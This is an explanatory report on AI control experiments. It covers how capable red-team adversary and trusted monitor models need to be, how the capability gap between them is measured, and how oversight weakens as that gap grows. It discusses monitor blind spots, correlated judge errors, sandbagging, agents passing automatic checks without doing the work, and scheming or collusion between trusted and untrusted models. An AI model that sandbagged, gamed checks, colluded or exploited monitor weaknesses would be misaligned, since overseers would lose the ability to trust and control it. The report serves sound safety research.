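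Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's tasks with work inside AI companies. In November 2026, he put the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. His figure for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks is four hours. Part of the gap is because METR times people who are new to a project, while employees already know their own code, but Naam finds that the gap is larger than this would explain.

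Control experiments usually resemble METR's tasks more than ordinary work, because they also need self-contained tasks that can be checked automatically. The benchmark is therefore a fair guide to what a model can do in such an experiment, but a poor guide to what it could do in a company or on other kinds of task. For example, in a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

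The tasks also leave out some of what makes the adversary's role hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involves another autonomous agent, though METR expects that competing with one would make a task harder, and very few punish a single mistake. An adversary has an opponent, and one mistake can give it away, so a model's time horizon in that role is probably shorter than on ordinary software tasks.

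The time horizon the adversary needs depends on the experiment. If the task is to write a short function, a few minutes is enough, and GPT-4 could do that in 2023. If the task is to make changes to a large codebase that would take a person a working day, only models from 2026 come close.

### Refusing the role

A capable model may refuse to play the adversary. If the strong adversary in the example refused in 60% of runs and otherwise behaved as before, the observed failure rate would fall from 36% to 14.4%, even though the overseer would be no better.

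Refusals already affect general benchmarks. SemiAnalysis notes that safety classifiers (filters that block some requests or answers) lowered some models' GDPx scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A service may also pass a request to a different model. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.2's score covers 113 tasks instead of 122 because the organisers excluded nine that used a fallback model. In a control experiment, such runs would test a model other than the intended adversary.

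The requests a model refuses also change between releases. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that it adjusted both models' refusals of high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to persuade. A red team's instructions can therefore work with one model and fail with a more capable successor.

Some developers keep versions of their models with fewer safety restrictions for testing. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls these "low-refusal models". Using one avoids most refusals to play the adversary, but outside researchers need the developer's permission if the model is closed.

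### Finding out why an adversary failed

A model that fails as the adversary may be incapable, badly prompted, refusing or holding back. Testers tell these causes apart through elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can.

Open refusals are the easiest to find, because they appear in the record of the run. Poor prompting takes more work to find. METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fixes avoidable errors. It then moves to a separate, larger set, so that it does not tune the set-up to the tasks that count. The Frontier Model Forum recommends varying the prompts and treating very uneven results on similar tasks as a sign that the test may be faulty.

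More attempts help to distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that rarely succeeds. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, six attempts have a 26% chance of including a success, while 100 attempts have a 99% chance. Six failures in six attempts are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 39%.

When a model fails at a task, a larger budget can rule out the explanation that it ran out of time or money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. Even with this budget, the weaker models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress, and their apparent gains turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

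When a model fails a task, human baselines can help show whether the task is at fault. METR generally gives its professionals the same instructions and tools as the agents. If skilled people also fail, the task may be broken or the instructions unclear. If they finish it easily, the problem is more likely the model or how the testers are using it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the comparison depends on how much time, outside help and incentive the people had.

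Testers also have to look for false successes. An agent may satisfy the automatic check without doing the work, which would inflate the first factor. METR searches its runs for this, partly with language models, and several people review the flagged runs.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the model would be trying to look incapable. Testers can compare its results across different kinds of assessment and look for scores lower than the others would predict, though such a score is only a hint of sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests and also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi takes this as a reason to worry about sandbagging, but says his concern is more general than these scores.

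Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, can address several of these explanations at once. It can reduce refusals and make the result depend less on the wording of the prompt. It may also bring out an ability that the model was withholding, but this isn't guaranteed. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate risks when they skip this step. When the essay was written, only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for particular dangerous tasks, and the author found limited evidence that it was doing so.

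### Does training reveal an ability or add one?

The main objection to fine-tuning is that it can give a model an ability it didn't have before. If a model fails at a task and then succeeds after fine-tuning on several hundred examples, the testers can't be sure whether they uncovered the ability or created it.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a similar concern about time horizons. In 2025, the strongest models had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A company could raise its model's score by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. Training could likewise raise an adversary's score if the training examples resemble the tasks in the experiment.

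Testers can reduce the problem by training the model on few examples and then testing it on different tasks. If a little training greatly improves performance on unfamiliar tasks, the model probably had the ability already. Gradual improvement only on tasks like the examples looks more like new learning, though neither pattern is conclusive.

How much the objection matters depends on what the experimenters want to know. If they want to know whether safeguards would stop a strong adversary, added ability does little harm because it makes the test more demanding. Redwood Research gives the adversary human help for the same reason. But if they want to know what one model could do in deployment, the trained version may be too strong a stand-in, and the developer might adopt safeguards that its model does not yet need.

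The extra margin may soon be needed. The Frontier Model Forum points out that prompting methods and tools often improve quickly after a model's release, so an ability nobody could bring out at launch may be accessible a few months later.

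## How capable must the trusted model be, and how capable may it be?

A control experiment needs a trusted model that is capable enough to follow the work it reviews, but not so capable that it might be able to scheme, since its developers would then lose their main reason for trusting it. For some tasks many models meet both conditions, and for others there may be none.

### What happens below the floor

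A trusted model below the capability floor still gives verdicts, so its incompetence is easy to miss. Suppose it rejects 60% of flawed programs and also 60% of sound ones. Its verdicts don't help distinguish flawed programs from sound ones, but experimenters who looked only at the first rate might think it was a useful reviewer. From an experiment with this reviewer, the developer would learn that an incompetent reviewer fails, but little about how the same safeguards would do with a competent one.

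Experimenters can detect the problem by measuring both the share of correct work the model accepts and the share of flawed work it rejects. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) average these two shares and call the result balanced accuracy. The reviewer in the example accepts 40% of correct programs and rejects 60% of flawed ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

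### Early studies of weak judges

Much of the evidence on how capable the trusted model must be comes from debate experiments in which a weaker language model judges stronger ones. Two large studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested are far behind the frontier.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judge models answer hard questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, argued for different answers and quoted passages that a tool checked against the text. The judges were right 48% of the time with no help, 54% with a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 76% after a debate. A judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

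These judges lacked information rather than skill, so their average scores are weak evidence about the minimum capability a trusted model needs. The differences between judges are more useful. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the four, stayed accurate when debates ran to six rounds, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also the most biased by an answer's position, and Khan and colleagues suspect that weaker models may have been guessing. GPT-3.5 was the trusted model in the first control paper.

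*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested gaps in skill. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, with 128 questions per task. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open-weight model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

On text questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than when it answered alone. GPT-3.5 gained a little, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant change. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when it judged copies of itself. Gemma 7B gained nothing even on tasks where the debaters could quote from an article hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the debates. This is the closest either study comes to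 identifying the minimum capability a judge needs.

They also let a single adviser choose which answer to defend. The judges were about as likely to believe the adviser when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, and a reviewer who judges this way mostly repeats the stronger model's opinion.

Both studies probably make the minimum capability a trusted model needs look lower than it is in a control experiment. In a debate, the judge has a helper as strong as the model it is checking, but a trusted model may have to work alone because a second copy of the untrusted model could collude with the first.

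### More recent judges

Zhou and colleagues studied reviewers without helpers. They had 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model review answers from all 15. Models that were better at solving medium-difficulty problems were also better at reviewing answers to them, but extra ability made little difference on easy problems. They describe the relationship on hard problems as "threshold-limited", which fits the idea that a reviewer needs some minimum ability.

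Stronger models also made mistakes that were harder to detect, so a reviewer that is good enough for one untrusted model may be too weak for its successor. In some cases, including some where strong models produced the answers, GPT-4o was no more useful as a reviewer than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a reason for caution about using a model's own score on a task to decide whether it can review that task. The paper tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and the weaker model judged the answer. In the debate version, the stronger model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. The table shows how much the debate improved the judge's score, which counts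 correct and incorrect answers equally so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column covers only the verdicts the judge got right with a critic present, and shows how often it checked the answer for itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Judge's own solve rate | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 14.0 | 98% |
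| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 | 91% |

Gemini 3 Flash used the critic well even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight. gpt-oss-20B solved most of the programming problems but did not use the critic well. Without a critic, it had checked the answer itself in 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the other models had said. The critics in the two unsuccessful pairs were also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they could do little to improve its verdicts.

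On code alone, the results would fit a minimum solve rate somewhere between 59% and 65%, but three pairs are far too few to establish one. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis for the same reason. The first pair's gain also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Gemma 3 4B, a weaker model, was right 72.3% of the time before the debates and 47.5% afterwards, which is about the level of guessing. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance.

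They tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is neither very small nor very large. When the gap is very small, the debater has little to teach the judge, but this limit on the judge's capability is unrelated to whether the judge is trustworthy. The human judges don't fit the pattern easily, because they improved from 41.3% to 57.6% even though the gap between them and the debater was presumably the widest.

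General ability is also an unreliable guide to how well a model judges. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which compares model and human ratings of debate speeches, Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better than GPT-4o. The safest way to find out whether a model is above the floor is to test it on the kind of work it will review, including work with planted flaws.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

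A blue team whose trusted model is near the floor could add more trusted models and let them vote. This works only if the models make different mistakes. When k judges have equal accuracy and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2. Since the formula approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, no number of similar judges with that correlation would be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set.

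The reviewers may also share blind spots with the model they review. Two accurate models will agree often by chance, so researchers have to correct for this before they can tell how similar the models are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected overlap of 82%. A common measure of similarity is

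(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

If the models in fact overlapped on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to account for the models' confidence and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports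 the same trend. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

An older model from the same developer is convenient, but it probably shares more blind spots with the untrusted model than an equally capable model from another developer would. Choosing another developer's model may help less among the most capable models, where Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations even between judges from different providers. A more capable trusted model may therefore add less to a panel of judges, even if it catches more on its own.

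These studies cover unintentional mistakes, mostly on questions with fixed answers. An adversary plants its flaw knowingly, so the flaw isn't a mistake that the two models share. The results on panels still apply, because reviewers who all lack the knowledge needed to spot a flaw will all miss it.

### Why weakness is a reason for trust

The argument for a ceiling on the trusted model's capability is that developers can trust a model without knowing its aims if tests show that it can't scheme. To scheme, a model has to understand its situation well enough to see that hiding its aims would help it, and it has to keep up the deception without giving itself away.

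The conclusion is only as certain as the tests, which can be wrong:

P(scheming) = P(able to scheme) × P(scheming, given that it is able)

A model's weakness is evidence about whether it is able to scheme. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% risk that its trusted model is scheming, and believes that 20% of models able to scheme would do so. It can then trust a model only if there is at most a 5% chance that the model is able to scheme. A developer that accepts the same risk but believes only 2% of such models would scheme could accept a 50% chance. The two developers could therefore see the same test results and set very different limits on how capable a trusted model may be.

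Nobody has measured the minimum or maximum capability for a trusted model, or found the level of ability at which scheming becomes possible. The maximum is therefore a judgment. Redwood Research's view that GPT-4 is too weak to plausibly be scheming is reasonable, but it is not an experimental finding.

Critics can also object that a model's weakness is only indirect evidence that it can't scheme. A model's skills are uneven, as the judging studies show, so a low score in programming doesn't guarantee poor strategic reasoning. In the worst case, a model would be too weak to review the work but still able to scheme.

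Low scores can also come from poor elicitation or sandbagging, which would make the trusted model look safer than it is. The concern about sandbagging is somewhat circular, since a model that deliberately hides its ability is already scheming.

A model that can't scheme can still be fooled. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B both became much less accurate judges when a single adviser argued for the wrong side of a claim about Covid or the climate.

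Reviewing and scheming draw on some of the same abilities, and this may be the most serious difficulty. To recognise deliberate sabotage, a reviewer has to consider what the author might be trying to achieve and how the work would look if the author were hiding something. The better a model becomes at this, the weaker the case that it couldn't scheme. How far the two sets of abilities overlap is unknown, and none of the judging studies above tested whether the judges could scheme.

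There are some reasons not to treat the ceiling as strict. A model capable of scheming may not do so, and one that does would still have to cooperate with the untrusted model to let harm through. Developers may also have years of experience with an older model, which is weak evidence about its aims. An experiment with a trusted model above the ceiling still shows how often an honest reviewer of that strength would catch the adversary, but the developer can't assume the reviewer will be honest in deployment.

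### How wide is the range?

Harder tasks require a more capable trusted model, but the upper limit on its capability depends mainly on the model rather than the task. The range of acceptable capability is therefore widest for simple work, such as short functions with a clear specification, which many models can review. It narrows as the work gets harder, and it will keep narrowing if the best trusted models stay near today's level.

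For some work, there may already be no model that is both capable enough to review it and weak enough to trust. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test in which frontier models compared two proposals for machine-learning research that differed only by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their answers depended on the order of the proposals. They also favoured specific detail and conventional practice, even when these contained the flaw. Real review is harder because the reviewer has no sound version for comparison. If models that developers already treat as untrusted can't do this reliably, a weaker trusted model probably can't either.

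Training can slightly reduce how capable the trusted model must be. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the correct verdicts from past debates, it judged about as well as Claude 2.1, which was a better judge than the original GPT-3.5-Turbo. Training it to imitate people's written reasoning made it a worse judge.

The minimum capability also depends on how many chances the reviewer gets to catch the adversary. If the reviewer notices only 20% of attempts but the adversary needs ten to do serious damage, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer might accept that, provided the reviewer doesn't also raise too many false alarms. The calculation assumes that the reviewer has an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt. If it misses 80% of attempts because it can't recognise one common kind of flaw, an adversary that uses only that kind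 will get past it all ten times.

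## How is the capability gap between two models measured?

Researchers have no agreed unit for the capability gap between an untrusted and a trusted model. They use people's votes, combined benchmark scores, training compute, release dates and scores on the task itself. These measures can give conflicting results for the same pair, sometimes even about which model is stronger.

### Elo ratings from people's votes

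An Elo rating, which comes from chess, is a score in which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. The best-known ratings for language models come from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the better one. The site then looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. If the stronger player leads by d points, the weaker player's chance of winning is

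p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The weaker player has a 36% chance of winning when it trails by 100 Elo points, 24% at 200 points and 9% at 400 points. The 10 and the 400 in the Elo formula are only conventions from chess, as Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

Every 200 points of lead multiplies the stronger model's odds of winning by about 3.2. If model A is 200 points ahead of B and B is 200 points ahead of C, then A is 400 points ahead of C, and the formula predicts that A beats C 91% of the time, even if no voter has compared them. The prediction will be wrong if C does unusually well against A.

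Votes measure which answer people prefer, and a voter who can't check a program may choose the answer with the better explanation. Engels and colleagues used Arena ratings as a stand-in for general ability but called them imperfect. In a simple counting game, some models, particularly the weaker ones, played better or worse than their ratings suggested. The ratings may partly reflect how well developers have tuned a model to people's preferences.

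Votes and benchmarks can rank the same company very differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that OpenAI was tenth in Arena's vote-based text ranking on 7 July 2026. Among the models released by then, Epoch AI scores only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro above OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score, draws on 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

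expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as the Elo curve, but the model is up against a benchmark instead of another model.

Epoch AI can estimate all these values together because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, since scores near either end are weak evidence of how strong it is. Because the index combines easy and hard benchmarks, it can compare frontier models with models that used 100,000 times less training compute, according to Epoch AI (2025).

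Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that there is no human baseline. An ECI score alone therefore can't show whether a trusted model is competent enough to review a task or too weak to scheme.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a gap of 24.2 points. GPT-6 Astra scored about 167 in September 2026 (166 in Lee's comparison), about 17 points above GPT-5. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives newer scores of 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

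According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. At the later rate, a model four months behind the frontier trails it by about 5 points. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the pair in the first control paper, were probably 7 to 13 points apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-3.5 at 118.6, 7.2 points below GPT-4. In Epoch AI's later table, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 and three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo score 113.0, 114.3 and 118.2, a gap of 8 to 13 points. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9, which could make the gap as small as 4 points.

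These scores are also uncertain. In the earlier table, the 90% interval runs from 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and from 115 to 133 for GPT-4, so the intervals overlap. GPT-4 was clearly the stronger model on programming tests, but the index can't measure the gap precisely. At the current pace, the frontier moves 7 to 13 points in roughly six to eleven months.

Experimenters should take both scores from the same edition of the index, because Epoch recalculates every score as new results arrive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported scores of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Epoch AI's table from around the start of September lists them at 161.6 and 162.5. The gap shrank from about two points to about one without a new release of either model.

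The index omits some models and measures others poorly. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a cybersecurity score but no general score. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very good in its own field, and developers can raise a score by optimising for well-known benchmarks.

### Training compute and release dates

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. It doesn't depend on any test, and it is a fair guide to capability within a single model family. The four models in Meta's first LLaMA family, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, have ECI scores of 96, 100, 107 and 110, in order of size.

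Training compute is much less useful for comparing models from different years, because training methods improve quickly. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of tens each year, or about 44 in one version of the analysis. If that is right, a new model could match a year-old one that used 44 times as much compute. Companies also rarely publish how much compute they used to train closed models.

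Training compute also leaves out how much computation a model uses to answer. Zvi reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 62 at its "high" setting and 65 at "max" on another combined index, from the company Artificial Analysis. The training is the same at both settings, so it can't explain the difference in scores, and experimenters need to report the setting they used for each model.

The number of months between releases is the easiest measure to find, but it can be badly wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant 12 days after GPT-5.5, and the newer model scores 15 points lower in Epoch AI's table. The pace of progress also varies. OpenAI's best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4 came out, but by almost 12 points in the nine months after GPT-5. So a trusted model a year older than the untrusted one could be almost as capable or far behind.

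### Scores on the task itself

Experimenters can also give both models the task they plan to use and compare the results. Unlike the general measures, this shows how much useful work the stronger model adds.

Percentage points are a poor unit for this gap when scores are close to 0% or 100%. On the LeetCode problems that OpenAI used in 2023, GPT-4 was 46 points ahead of GPT-3.5 on easy problems, 16 points ahead on medium ones and 7 points ahead on hard ones. The gap looks small on the hard problems because both models failed nearly all of them.

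Odds are a better basis for comparison than percentage points, and both Elo and the ECI use them. Raising a success rate from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, while raising it from 89% to 99% multiplies them by about 12, although both are gains of ten points.

A measurement on a small set of tasks will also be noisy. If one model succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and the other on 50 of a different 100, the 10-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Using the same tasks for both models usually reduces the error. The result still applies only to that kind of task, and it measures how well the models do the work, not how well they review it.

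### Three kinds of pair

An experimenter can pair a larger and a smaller model from one generation, a newer and an older model from one developer, or a closed model and an open-weight one. All the scores in this table come from the same edition of the ECI.

| Kind of pair | Stronger model | Weaker model | Time between releases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sizes | GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-5 nano (141.1) | none | 8.9 |
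| Two sizes | GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) | GPT-5.6 Luna (156.2) | none | 4.9 |
| Two generations | GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 11 months | 11.1 |
| Two generations | Claude Opus 5 (161.6) | Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) | 8 months | 11.6 |
| Closed and open-weight | GPT-5 (150.0) | gpt-oss-120b (140.7) | 2 days | 9.3 |
| Closed and open-weight | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | GLM-5.2 (152.0) | 1 week | 10.5 |

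The gap is between 9 and 12 points in five of the six pairs, but the pairs differ in other ways. Two sizes of model from the same generation are probably the most likely to share blind spots. The smaller model can also be more capable than its name suggests. GPT-5.6 Luna has the same score as GPT-5.3 Codex, which led Epoch AI's index in February 2026. A developer that considered GPT-5.3 Codex too capable to trust then would need a reason other than lower capability to trust Luna when it came out in July.

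When the two models come from different generations, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the developer knows the older model better, but the experimenter can choose only from the capability gaps between models already released.

A closed model and another developer's open-weight model probably share fewer blind spots than two models from the same developer. But Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, so the real capability gap may be larger than the index shows.

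### When equal general gaps hide different task gaps

Two pairs of models with nearly equal gaps in general capability can have very different gaps on the task used in an experiment. On the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 is 3.6 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which is about 3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives all three models' scores on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, and AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. A negative number in the table means the model with the lower ECI score did better.

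| Pair | ECI gap | FrontierSWE v2 gap | AutomationBench gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Carbon | 3.6 | 8.7 | −2.5 |
| Carbon and Astra | about 3 | −4.3 | 12.5 |

A team that relied on the ECI for a programming experiment would have chosen Carbon as the stronger model and Astra as the weaker one, although Astra was stronger at programming. The gaps in general capability are also uncertain, because the 90% intervals for recent frontier models extend about three points either way and Astra's score comes from an earlier edition.

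A score for the relevant field can reveal some of these differences. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5's general score was two points below Claude Fable 5's, but The Decoder reported that both scored 161 on software engineering.

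Even if each model were equally good at every task, the gap between two models would vary by task, because some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same 10-point ECI gap therefore corresponds to 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

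Engels and colleagues describe the relationship between a model's general rating and its task rating as a sloping line with two flat ends. Below some level of general ability, a model can't do the task at all, and a little more ability makes no difference. Above a second level, the model already does the task as well as possible, so extra ability doesn't help. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, for example, always draw. Between the two levels, the task rating rises steadily with the general rating.

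Suppose one model leads another by 200 general Elo points. If each general point adds one point on the task, the weaker model should win 24% of the time. If each adds half a point, the lead on the task is 100 points and the weaker model should win 36% of the time. If both models are past the second level, each should win half the time.

The slope can also depend on a model's role, so Engels and colleagues give every model one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. The relevant gap in a control experiment is between the untrusted model's adversary rating and the trusted model's overseer rating, which neither Arena nor the ECI measures.

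## How does oversight change as the gap grows?

Oversight generally becomes less reliable as the capability gap grows, but how quickly depends on the task, and on some tasks a wider gap does little harm. The most direct evidence comes from Engels and colleagues, who had 14 language models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. Research on weak-to-strong generalization is also relevant because it tests how much a strong model can learn from a weaker one's flawed answers.

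### Two ratings for each model

In each game, Engels and colleagues paired every overseer with every adversary and recorded how often the overseer won. They fitted overseer and adversary Elo ratings to these results and compared them with the models' general ratings from Arena.

They expected each role rating to follow a curve with a floor, a rising stretch and a plateau. For a model with general rating g, the curve is

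role rating = L, if g ≤ g₁

role rating = L + α(g − g₁), if g₁ < g < g₂

role rating = L + α(g₂ − g₁), if g ≥ g₂

Here L is the rating at the floor, g₁ and g₂ are the general ratings where the rise begins and ends, and α is the slope.

Fourteen models are few for fitting a curve with four adjustable numbers, so the researchers also tried simpler curves without the floor, the plateau or both. They chose among the curves with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a curve for each adjustable number, so a more complicated curve ranks higher only if it fits the data considerably better.

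The first test of the idea used a counting game with no oversight in it. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play for it. The weakest models often broke the rules, so their ratings were all about equally low. Among stronger models, ratings rose with general ability until the models found the winning strategy, after which further ability made no difference.

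The curve implies that gaps of the same size can affect oversight differently, depending on how they arise. How much harder oversight becomes depends on the adversary's slope if experimenters widen the gap by choosing a stronger adversary, and on the overseer's slope if they widen it by choosing a weaker overseer.

### Why weak models are uninformative

Testing an adversary on the floor of the curve reveals almost nothing about how a stronger one would perform. Suppose the adversary's floor ends at a general rating of 1100 and the slope above it is 1. The same overseer might then stop adversaries rated 1000 and 1100 in 90% of games each. Above 1100, the curve predicts that each extra point of general rating adds a point to the adversary's rating in the game, so the overseer would stop stronger adversaries less often. Experimenters who tested only the first two could wrongly conclude that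 stronger adversaries are no harder to oversee.

| Adversary's general rating | Role points above the floor | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0 | 90% |
| 1100 | 0 | 90% |
| 1300 | 200 | 74% |
| 1500 | 400 | 47% |

The experimenters need at least two adversaries above the floor to estimate the slope and find where the rise begins. Running the two weak adversaries thousands more times would only make the 90% figure more precise.

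An overseer that scores at the floor causes the opposite mistake. Replacing it with a slightly better model that also scores at the floor doesn't improve the results, so the experimenters might abandon a safeguard that would have worked with a capable overseer. A programming experiment with 2021 models would probably have had both problems.

Results on the plateau are also hard to extend to other work, because two models that play a simple game equally well may differ greatly in skill at tasks that have no perfect strategy.

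### The debate game

In the debate game, the judge is the overseer. The stronger model plays both debaters and wins if the judge chooses the wrong answer.

Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four public datasets: TruthfulQA, BoolQ, the reading test QuALITY and the logic test PrOntoQA. Each debate lasted three rounds. The debaters could see all the earlier arguments, and they and the judge could reason before answering. If a question was about an article, the judge could not read the article.

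The main results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models with higher general ratings were better judges, but they were hardly any better at making a judge choose the wrong answer. On this evidence, using much stronger debaters would do little harm to oversight, but using a weaker judge would make it worse.

One debater always argues for the truth, which probably explains part of this result, so it may be less encouraging for oversight than it sounds. A more capable model makes both debaters more persuasive, and the two improvements may cancel out. A control experiment usually has no equally capable model arguing the honest side, so the adversary's slope is likely to be steeper.

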